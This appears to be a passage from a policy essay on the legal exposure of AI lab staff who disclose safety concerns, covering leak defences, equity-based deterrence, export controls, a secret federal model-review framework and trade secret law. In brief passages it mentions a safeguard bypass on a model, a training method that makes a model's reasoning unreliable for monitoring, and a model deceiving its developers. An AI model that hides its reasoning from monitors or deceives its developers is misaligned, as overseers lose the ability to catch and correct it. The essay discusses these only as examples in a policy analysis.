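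Critics object that such a defence lets individuals override lawful secrecy decisions. Millions of people hold security clearances, and voters elected none of them to make those decisions. The Hudson Institute essay argues that low-level leakers know too little to judge the damage, and calls their disclosures "an assault on democratic procedures". It proposes resolving the double standard by exempting senior officials from the secrecy rules, because the president appoints them and answers for their mistakes. That would at least make clear whom the law spares, but it would also turn the Petraeus outcome into official policy.

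Jaffer replies that a leaker who misjudged the public interest would still go to prison, so the defence would not cause a flood of leaks. He observes that people can plead self-defence to a charge of killing, and nobody thinks this weakens the ban on murder. Benkler disputes the idea that secret decisions are properly accountable. For the wiretapping programme's first two years, the White House let only one lawyer in the office responsible for judging its legality know enough to assess it. The chief judge of the surveillance court and a few members of Congress also knew of the programme, yet it continued until early 2007.

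These replies do not fully answer the objection, because a court can decide afterwards whether to punish a leaker but cannot make the information secret again. The objection is strongest against someone who releases files in bulk, and weaker against someone who describes a single programme to a careful newspaper. It is weaker still against staff at an AI lab, because no elected official decided that the lab's evaluation results should be secret.

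Even a good defence doesn't help people whose cases never reach court. Three NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained through internal channels about a costly surveillance system and gave nothing to the press, but agents raided their homes. Jesselyn Radack, a Justice Department lawyer, told the press about unclassified emails suggesting that the government had violated a terrorism suspect's right to a lawyer. She was never charged, but Benkler writes that she lost jobs because of pressure on her employers. Lab staff are more likely to face penalties like hers than a criminal trial.

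### How a small risk deters

Only about one leak referral in fifty has led to charges, but the risk may still deter sources, because people consider how much they could lose as well as how likely they are to lose it. Suppose a lab employee has $2 million of equity in the company and thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it by making a safety disclosure. The expected loss is $100,000. Because the employee gains nothing personally, disclosing is like donating that amount to the public. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's exit agreements once put former employees' vested equity at risk.

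| Equity at stake | 1% chance of loss | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |

If the shares become five times as valuable, the expected loss increases as much as it would if the perceived risk of losing them rose from 1% to 5%. A lab whose valuation rises sharply may therefore deter more disclosures without punishing anyone more often.

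Most people would also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk this large. Suppose the employee has another $500,000 in savings, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, a common assumption in economics. Losing the equity would leave them with a fifth of their $2.5 million. They would pay up to $2.5 million × (1 − 0.2^0.05), or about $193,000, to remove the 5% risk. On top of this, they may have to pay legal costs even if the company never touches the shares.

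Perceived risk deters people, and it may be far from the true risk. If managers never say how they would respond to a disclosure, staff have to guess from the few cases they have heard about. One well-publicised dismissal might raise an employee's estimate of the risk from 1% to 20%. With $2 million at stake, that would raise the expected loss from $20,000 to $400,000. But some people ignore small risks, and someone who has already sold their shares has much less to fear.

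An employee who is certain of an imminent catastrophe may well accept a $100,000 expected loss. One with a worrying but ambiguous test result is more likely to stay silent, or to wait until they have left and sold their shares. Early warnings could be lost this way even if the worst dangers eventually came out. Jaffer thinks secrecy law may have caused similar delays in government. He suggests that with a public-interest defence, someone might have leaked the Bush administration's torture memos in 2002, when officials wrote them, or revealed the NSA's collection of phone records in 2003, a decade before Snowden did.

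This chilling effect is hard to measure because leaks that people decide against leave no record. Jaffer argues from how incentives generally work, and his examples are guesses about what might have happened. The government's referral figures are rough evidence, and at first sight they count against him. Even after the Obama-era prosecutions and Manning's long sentence, agencies referred about three times as many leaks in 2017 as in an average year under Obama.

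The prosecutions may still have deterred some people despite that increase. Agencies may have reported a larger share of leaks, and a divisive new president may have given officials more reason to talk. The figures also combine political gossip with evidence of wrongdoing, so a rise in leaked gossip could hide a fall in leaks about wrongdoing. For AI labs, an anonymous survey of staff before and after a well-known dismissal would be better evidence, especially if it asked whether they had kept a specific concern to themselves.

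### What a lab would have to put in writing

Benkler and Jaffer write about the government, so applying their argument to AI labs is an inference. A lab that tolerates safety disclosures is in much the same position as the executive branch, because it both suffers the embarrassment and chooses the penalty. It could become less tolerant under a new chief executive, before a stock market flotation, or after a single leak that loses it a large customer. New managers could then punish staff for disclosures the old ones had tolerated. Anyone persuaded by the discretion argument should therefore want written limits on enforcement instead of informal tolerance.

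A lab could adapt Benkler's test by promising not to dismiss, sue or take equity from anyone who discloses what they reasonably believe to be a serious danger or a failure in the lab's safety work. The promise could exclude model weights, training methods and details that would help an attacker. The lab should also specify which recipients the promise covers, and give disputed cases to someone other than the managers whom the disclosure criticises. The same rules should apply to executives who brief reporters, to avoid a double standard like the one in the Petraeus case.

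A policy the company can rewrite at will would offer little more security than tolerance does. A contract term would be stronger, particularly if it prevented later changes from affecting disclosures already made. Even then, a company could dismiss someone for a disclosure and give another reason. A flat promise never to cancel vested equity would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove why the company had acted. Someone whose equity had vested would also no longer have to weigh losing the $2 million.

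Written limits could leave some people worse off. Once a lab lists the disclosures it permits, its managers may feel freer to punish the rest, including some they would previously have ignored. Staff who now talk to newspapers without consequences would have the most to lose if the list covered only disclosures to regulators and outside evaluators.

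## The view that AI secrets need stricter protection, whoever receives them

People who worry most about foreign rivals think that what someone disclosed matters more than who received it. If Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets for China's benefit, had given them to a newspaper that printed them in full, engineers in China could still have read them. On this view, a well-meaning source who publishes a training method does at least as much damage as a spy who sells it, because publication reaches every rival at once.

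In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, made an early case for much stricter secrecy. He expected the methods labs were developing to become the country's most important defence secrets, yet he thought the labs guarded them no better than an ordinary start-up. He wrote that thousands of people had access, that some of them talked about their work at parties, and that a Chinese company could hire any of them. He wanted labs to vet and monitor the few dozen people who needed the details of each breakthrough. Eventually, he thought, only the government could protect these secrets well enough, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison.

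One of his examples is Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which Fermi left unpublished at Leo Szilard's urging. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and chose heavy water for their reactors, which held them back. An ordinary journal article might have corrected their error without a spy. Some historians think cost influenced the choice of heavy water more than the error did, because German army officials knew that purer graphite might work.

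Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, explain why methods are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, but a method exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and it may be short enough to pass on in conversation. The twenty experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who give something away in casual talk. They thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could plausibly obtain secrets through a former employee.

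The same researchers cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, 18 months of progress cuts the requirement by a factor of 2^(18/8), or about 4.8. A rival who obtained 18 months of unpublished methods could do with $1 billion of computing what would otherwise cost nearly $5 billion. Most leaks would give away far less, because the estimate covers the whole field's progress, much of it published, and a press source would seldom reveal more than one method. The rival would also need the chips and engineers to use the method.

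The recipient still matters, partly because it is a good clue to what was disclosed. A spy picks material that is useful to a foreign state, whereas a press source usually picks material that shows misconduct, and an editor can remove details before printing it. The lab also learns from publication what it has lost, while a rival who buys a method in secret can exploit it for years. But neither point helps someone who posts complete training code online. US law already follows the security view on some subjects. Section 798, for example, bans disclosing communications intelligence to any unauthorised person.

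### Separating the concern from the secret

How much this view would restrict safety disclosures depends on whether staff can report a danger without revealing the technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods labs should keep secret, but they define algorithmic insights as know-how that materially improves AI systems. Under a test based on that definition, information is a technical secret if a rival could use it to build a better model. The table applies this test to five concerns and also considers the risk that disclosure would help an attacker. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

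| Concern | What outsiders need to know | What the source can leave out | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers ignored a test result | The result, its date and who saw it | The test questions and the model's answers | Almost entirely |
| The lab hid an incident | What the system did and whom it affected | Any software flaw that nobody has fixed | Almost entirely |
| A model can help people attack computer systems | The kind of help and how skilled the test subjects were | The transcripts | Mostly |
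| A safeguard is weak | That it fails, how often, and how long the lab has known | The steps that defeat it | Mostly |
| A training method makes a model harder to monitor | What the method does to the model | The code and data, though experts may want them | Partly |

A complaint that managers ignored a test result is easy to separate from technical secrets because it is about what the managers did. A rival might learn from it that a certain capability is possible, which can be valuable, but not how to produce it.

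The weak safeguard is a harder case. In June 2026, for example, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic later described the problem publicly in a sentence that did not explain how the bypass worked. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes that sentence. Anyone could then know that the safeguards had failed without being able to defeat them.

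An employee who claimed that a safeguard was weak would have trouble proving it, because the best evidence is the method for bypassing it. If the employee responsibly leaves that method out, the company can more easily contradict the claim. A regulator or outside evaluator could solve this by testing the bypass in private and publishing only the conclusion. So even if AI secrets need stricter protection, it matters who receives them, because some recipients can check a secret without spreading it.

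The safety concern is hardest to separate from the secret when it involves a training method. Suppose a lab starts rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks harmless, and as a result staff can no longer rely on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A source could explain this in a sentence, and specialists would see the danger without any code. But if the same technique also made the model much more capable, a rival might need only that sentence to copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

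Most safety disclosures are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. The security argument therefore justifies strict rules on weights, training recipes and working attacks, but gives little support to a confidentiality agreement that covers every test score and internal disagreement.

Stricter secrecy can also stop staff from noticing a danger. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole of a project. At the two highest of their five security levels, a lab might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. They discuss the harm to productivity, but safety work would suffer too. A researcher who sees only one part of a system may not realise that the whole is dangerous, and may have no colleague who is allowed to check.

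### The Smyth Report

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, tried to limit leaks by publishing an official account of its work. The US Army released the account, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected its scientists to start talking once the bombs had made their work famous, and the account would show them what they could discuss. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

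Groves's advisers gave Smyth written rules for what he could publish. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something that competent scientists already knew, could work out, or could discover with a small team in a college laboratory within a year. The report explains a good deal of physics but leaves out implosion, the technique that set off the plutonium bomb. Critics complained that it still showed other countries which approaches had worked, and the Soviet Union soon published a translation.

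An AI lab could borrow the idea by regularly publishing its test results, incidents and safety disputes with the technical details removed. Staff would then know what they could safely talk about, and fewer of them would have reason to go to a newspaper. But an institution that writes the account of its own work can leave out dissent along with technical details. In July 1945, Szilard and dozens of other project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition contained no bomb design, yet the Army kept it secret for years, and Smyth's report did not mention it.

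### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

A law to protect AI methods regardless of the recipient could follow the Atomic Energy Act's rule for nuclear weapons information, known as "born secret" because it applies from the moment anyone creates the information. The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in 1979.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and factory tours. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political monthly, to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government offered to help rewrite the article without the sensitive parts, and sued to stop publication when the magazine refused.

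Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He doubted that Morland's article was a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it could help another country build one sooner. He found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy, in effect ruling that Morland could make his argument without publishing them.

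In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, and the government gave up its case for the injunction. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case showed how hard it is to keep a secret that outsiders can work out for themselves, as rival labs often do with AI methods.

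No born-secret law, which would classify information from the moment it is created, covers AI in general, and a new one would face a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The case for treating a written account of a failed safety test as speech is much stronger than the case for treating weights as speech.

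### Export controls

Export controls are the closest existing rules to a ban on sharing AI technology. Under Commerce Department regulations, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under section 793 of the Espionage Act.

On June 12, 2026, after learning of the Fable 5 bypass, the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department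 exempted those foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew all the restrictions on June 30, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.

The legal basis was shaky. The department relied on its powers to control emerging technologies and to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised publicly that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

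Whether export law covers a safety disclosure depends largely on whether it contains "technology", which the law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This definition is close to the separability test. A training method would usually qualify if the model itself were a controlled item, but a memo showing that managers ignored a warning would not. Instructions for defeating a safeguard are harder to classify, because someone might need them to use the model for hacking.

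The regulations also contain an exception that conflicts with the security view. They generally do not apply to unclassified technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example on a public website. The exception extends to algorithms submitted to a newspaper's editors for publication. An employee might therefore need a licence to explain a training method to one foreign colleague, but not to publish it.

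The exception exists largely to protect open science, and its wording does not require the owner's permission. A court might still be reluctant to excuse a leaker on that ground, and the lab could sue either way. After publication, little is left to control. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they are public. Anyone who thinks a published method is as dangerous as a stolen one would need a different law.

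### The federal access framework

Ten days before it restricted Anthropic's models, the administration announced a voluntary arrangement with the labs. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how well they can find and exploit software flaws.

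The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute. In practice, the labs still have reason to cooperate. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now in effect need the government's approval.

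Classified testing could change the legal position of some lab staff. Officials can generally classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so a lab's own test results remain company secrets. But the order allows officials to share with developers their classified assessments of a model's ability to attack computer systems. An employee who gave one to a reporter could be committing a crime under section 793. If the lab's own test had found the same weakness, disclosing that result would normally be a matter for the employer.

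The order's testing process covers only cyber capabilities, which limits this risk. A finding that a model deceives its developers, or that managers cut a safety team's budget, would not become classified through it.

The order also makes the government's access to models subject to "insider-risk" and "nondisclosure requirements". These requirements seem intended to stop officials from leaking a lab's property, but the framework might also impose duties on the lab's employees. Outsiders cannot check, because the government has kept the framework secret. Officials finished it around the start of August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that they had still not published it. Conner (2026) was still asking in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covered and who had access to the text.

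Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August and sued for it on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, gives the group's reasons, mainly that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

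In a letter of October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index. One record is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages telling AI labs which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld the framework and the messages under the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, among other grounds.

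That exemption applies only to properly classified information. If the government is right to rely on it, an employee who told a reporter how officials review the company's models could be disclosing classified information without revealing anything technical. The security argument is weak here because a rival cannot build a powerful model from a description of the review procedure, although an attacker might benefit from knowing which organisations have early access to one.

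The Anthropic episode also showed that officials may act outside the framework. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the export order came before the classified testing process could have started. The order followed a warning from another company, so a safety finding given privately to the government helped cause an 18-day shutdown. Reporting a weakness to officials may keep the technical details out of the newspapers, but it can still have large and sudden consequences.

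### Clearances and government contracts

The labs do not publish how many of their staff hold security clearances, but some of their government contracts are public. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI has since signed a contract to provide AI services on classified systems. OpenAI has said that cleared engineers and safety researchers would take part.

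Anthropic was also negotiating over classified work, but the talks broke down. According to the Brennan Center, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 because it would not drop contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

Most lab employees probably have no security clearance. Those who do must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government in addition to their employer's, and the government agreement still binds them after they leave the job. If they gave a reporter classified information from that work, they would be in much the same position as the contractors whom prosecutors charged in 2026. The history of press-leak prosecutions is therefore direct evidence of the risk they face, though only an analogy for colleagues without clearances.

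## How trade secret and contract law treat a spy, a competitor and a safety discloser

Lab staff without security clearances can still go to federal prison for disclosing their employer's trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes trade secret theft a crime in two situations. Section 1831 of title 18, written for spies, applies when the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Section 1832, written for commercial thieves, applies when the theft is meant to make money for someone other than the owner. Neither section mentions the press, so a source who warns the public commits one of these crimes only if the disclosure meets one of these tests.

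### The two crimes

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* contains both sections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains how courts and prosecutors interpret them.

| | Section 1831 | Section 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent it controls | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic only |
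| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | Intent or knowledge |
| Link to a product or service in commerce | Not required | Required |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Usual maximum fine for an individual | $5 million | $250,000 |

Both crimes cover copying, photographing, emailing and uploading a secret as well as physically taking it. The Justice Department has argued that they also cover an employee who memorises a secret, though it advises prosecutors to look for tangible evidence of copying. Neither crime requires the benefit to materialise, and an attempt carries the same penalty as a completed theft.

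The information must also qualify as a trade secret. Labs can easily show that they took reasonable steps to protect it, since courts accept measures such as limiting access and having staff sign confidentiality agreements. They would find it harder to show that some safety disclosures contain anything of value to a rival. A rival could profit from a training recipe, and perhaps from a report showing which safeguards don't work. But a defendant could argue that a memo showing that managers ignored a warning is not a trade secret, because it embarrasses the lab without helping a rival build anything.

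### Why a press disclosure fits neither crime well

Suppose a researcher gives a newspaper a confidential test report, takes no payment and wants only to warn the public. Prosecutors could probably prove the harm that section 1832 requires, because the researcher only had to know that the lab would suffer some disadvantage. Proving the economic benefit would be much harder. The researcher may know that the newspaper will sell more subscriptions, but under section 1832 the researcher must have intended someone to profit. The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, concludes that a person who does not intend anyone to gain economically "cannot be prosecuted under § 1832".

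Section 793 of the Espionage Act has no such limit, so the criminal law on company secrets distinguishes a press source from a thief more clearly than the law on government secrets distinguishes a press source from a spy.

A prosecutor could still bring a charge under section 1832 if the source had a financial motive, such as a book contract, a bet against the company's shares or a job offer from a rival. A source who publishes a training method so that other developers can use it also risks prosecution, even if the source earns nothing, because the disclosure is meant to benefit others. Someone who reveals only that a safeguard failed has no such purpose.

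The best-known criminal trade secret case resembling a press leak is probably Alex Kibkalo's. Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee, sent unreleased Windows software to a French technology blogger in 2012. He pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2014 and received three months in prison. He had also passed on a kit that Microsoft used to stop software piracy, so prosecutors could point to people who might profit. His case shows that giving secrets to a writer is no defence. But he was reportedly angry about a performance review and was not exposing a danger, so the case does not show how a court would treat a disclosure made purely as a warning.

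Section 1831 is a less obvious threat to a press source, but its wording is broader. It requires no economic benefit, and it covers someone who merely knows that a foreign government will benefit. An employee who posted complete training code online, aware that a foreign state's laboratories would use it, might violate it without wanting to help them. Prosecutors would have to prove that the employee knew the government itself, or something it controls, would benefit. Knowing that foreign companies in general would gain would not be enough. An account of an ignored test result would be very unlikely to qualify.

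Under the Justice Department's internal *Economic Espionage* policy, a section 1831 charge needs approval from the head of the department's National Security Division. For both crimes, prosecutors should consider whether a foreign government was involved, how much economic harm the owner suffered and how well a civil suit would work. A safety disclosure to a newspaper would be unlikely to involve a foreign government but could cause the owner serious economic harm. As with the government's leak policy, officials could change these priorities without asking Congress. Criminal trade secret charges were once rare, but leaders of both parties have pushed for more over the past decade, according to Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025).

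If neither section fits, prosecutors can charge a different crime. Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception but does not require that a third party benefit. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a case about a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who tipped off stockbrokers before his columns appeared, the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential information counts as property. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, but since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), employees do not break that law merely by misusing files they were entitled to open.

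The way someone collects information can itself also be a crime. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI employee in October 2026 on a charge of intercepting conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the engineer wanted to record sensitive discussions of the company's technology. Nobody has suggested that this was a safety disclosure, but a researcher who secretly recorded a meeting to expose a danger could face the same charge, whoever was meant to hear the recording.

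### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account, many of them about the data centres Google uses to train AI models. During that period he was secretly affiliated with a Chinese start-up, and then he founded one himself.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the section 1831 charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had not passed the secrets on. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in April 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that the crime required only an intention to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had interpreted section 1831 in much the same way in *United States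 v. Zheng* (2024). Even so, Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself.

After a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, the Justice Department pointed to his application for a talent plan, in which he said he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But in August, Judge Chhabria threw out the seven economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. At an earlier hearing, he had called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding intended to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial had linked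 Ding's colleagues in China to the government. He found that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after the last upload.

Ding's seven convictions for ordinary trade secret theft stood. The court sentenced him to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese firms.

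Ding's case is not legally a foreign-agent case unless the government wins its appeal. His sentence was slightly shorter than Stephen Kim's and far shorter than Reality Winner's, though Kim and Winner each disclosed only one report. One judge's sentence is weak evidence of a pattern, but it suggests that courts may treat AI secrets less seriously than defence secrets, even when the thief hopes to sell to a foreign government. If prosecutors could not prove the required intent against the founder of a Chinese AI company, they would struggle to prove it against someone who spoke only to an American newspaper.

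Other prosecutions in the industry also look like commercial theft. In 2026 the Justice Department charged three engineers over confidential Google files. According to the indictment, two of them moved files to a messaging platform while working at Google, and copies later ended up on personal devices and other companies' work devices.

### What a company can do without a prosecutor

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a lab can sue someone in federal court for disclosing a trade secret they had a duty to keep. The lab does not have to prove that anyone was supposed to benefit. A spy, an engineer who joins a competitor and a researcher who calls a newspaper can all be liable on the same basis. What they did with the secret mostly affects how much they have to pay.

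Courts usually award the owner's losses, plus any gain to the defendant that those losses do not already cover. A source who earned nothing has no such gain, so the lab would have to prove its own losses. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the basic award, plus legal fees. A proven loss of $5 million could cost the defendant $15 million before fees. Someone who went to a newspaper to prevent harm would have a good argument that the disclosure was not malicious. A company that sues in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

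A lab that learned of a disclosure in advance would probably ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding it. In extreme cases, a judge can have the material seized before the defendant knows about the case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate committee that considered the law expected judges to use this power against people about to go abroad or share the secret with a third party. That description would also cover someone about to give the secret to a newspaper. Before ordering a seizure, the judge must find that an ordinary order would not work. The judge must also hold a hearing within seven days.

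Once a journalist has the information, the lab's position is weaker. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a car enthusiast from publishing Ford's internal documents, including some about problems with a Mustang engine, on his website. The judge thought Lane had probably broken trade secret law but held that the First Amendment did not allow an order against publication. Apple sued the unknown people who had leaked plans for a music accessory to two websites, but in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped it from using subpoenas to identify them. That ruling is encouraging for sources at labs in California, although a federal court hearing a federal trade secret claim would not necessarily follow the state's rules on journalists' sources.

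Both rulings protected the people who published, but neither would have helped a source whom the company identified by other means, such as its own access logs.

### The immunity for reports to officials

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also created an exception for some whistleblowers, now section 1833(b) of title 18. People are immune from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. According to GovInfo's official text, they may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, and someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give it to their lawyer and use it in the case.

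The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press, because a reporter is neither an official nor a lawyer. The law allows people to reach an official "indirectly", but the disclosure must be made in confidence, and giving a story to a newspaper is not confidential. The immunity also does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, because they are private organisations.

The table assumes that a lab employee passes on a document containing a trade secret without permission.

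| Recipient | Federal trade secret crime | Trade secret suit by the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | Section 1831 | Possible |
| Competitor | Section 1832 | Possible |
| Newspaper or outside evaluator, for nobody's gain | Probably none | Possible |
| Official or lawyer, in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law | Immune | Immune |

Even for reports to officials, the immunity covers only suspected violations of law, and many of the dangers that worry lab staff are not clearly illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that releases a model able to plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could bypass, and misrepresents its test results. They consider it highly uncertain whether this would be unlawful. The employee might be able to report the false statements, but a company that was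 honest about its weak safeguards might break no law.

The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so it does not expressly stop a claim for breach of contract. It may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because the immunity was a defence that the employee would have to support with evidence.

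An employer's contracts covering confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits this notice from an employee's contract cannot recover the additional damages or legal fees from that employee. A researcher can therefore read the employment agreement to check whether a lab has told its staff about this right.

### Whom AI companies have sued

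The best-known trade secret suits in the industry concern competitors. xAI sued Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged in its complaint that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, resigned three days later, and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

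Apple made similar accusations against OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple claims that one of them, Liu, kept a company laptop after leaving and found that he could still open Apple's network storage. He allegedly told a former colleague that this was "so funny" and downloaded dozens of files. Apple also claims that OpenAI used job interviews and suppliers to learn about Apple's hardware (Forlini, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, 2026). No court has tested these claims.

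The alleged beneficiary in both cases was a wealthy rival. Companies have a strong commercial reason to bring such suits, since they may recover damages and slow a competitor down. Suing a researcher who talked to a newspaper would recover little, so suits against researchers may be rare only because they are a bad investment. Their rarity does not show that labs regard these disclosures as permissible.

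### Confidentiality agreements

A contract can protect more than trade secret law does. If an agreement covers all non-public information, an employee can breach it by revealing a memo that would be useless to competitors. But courts can refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and they have sometimes done so for people who reported crimes to the authorities. Bullock and Arnold think this principle, or state whistleblower law, might defeat a suit against a genuine AI whistleblower, but that the threat of a suit could still keep people quiet.

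Courts are less sympathetic to people who take far more than they need. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's data. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in a public-policy exception to such agreements, but said that anyone relying on it would have to justify taking the documents. A lab employee who copied a single test report would be in a much better position than one who downloaded a whole project folder. But *Cafasso* concerned a fraud claim under a federal statute, and a newspaper source would have no such statute to rely on.

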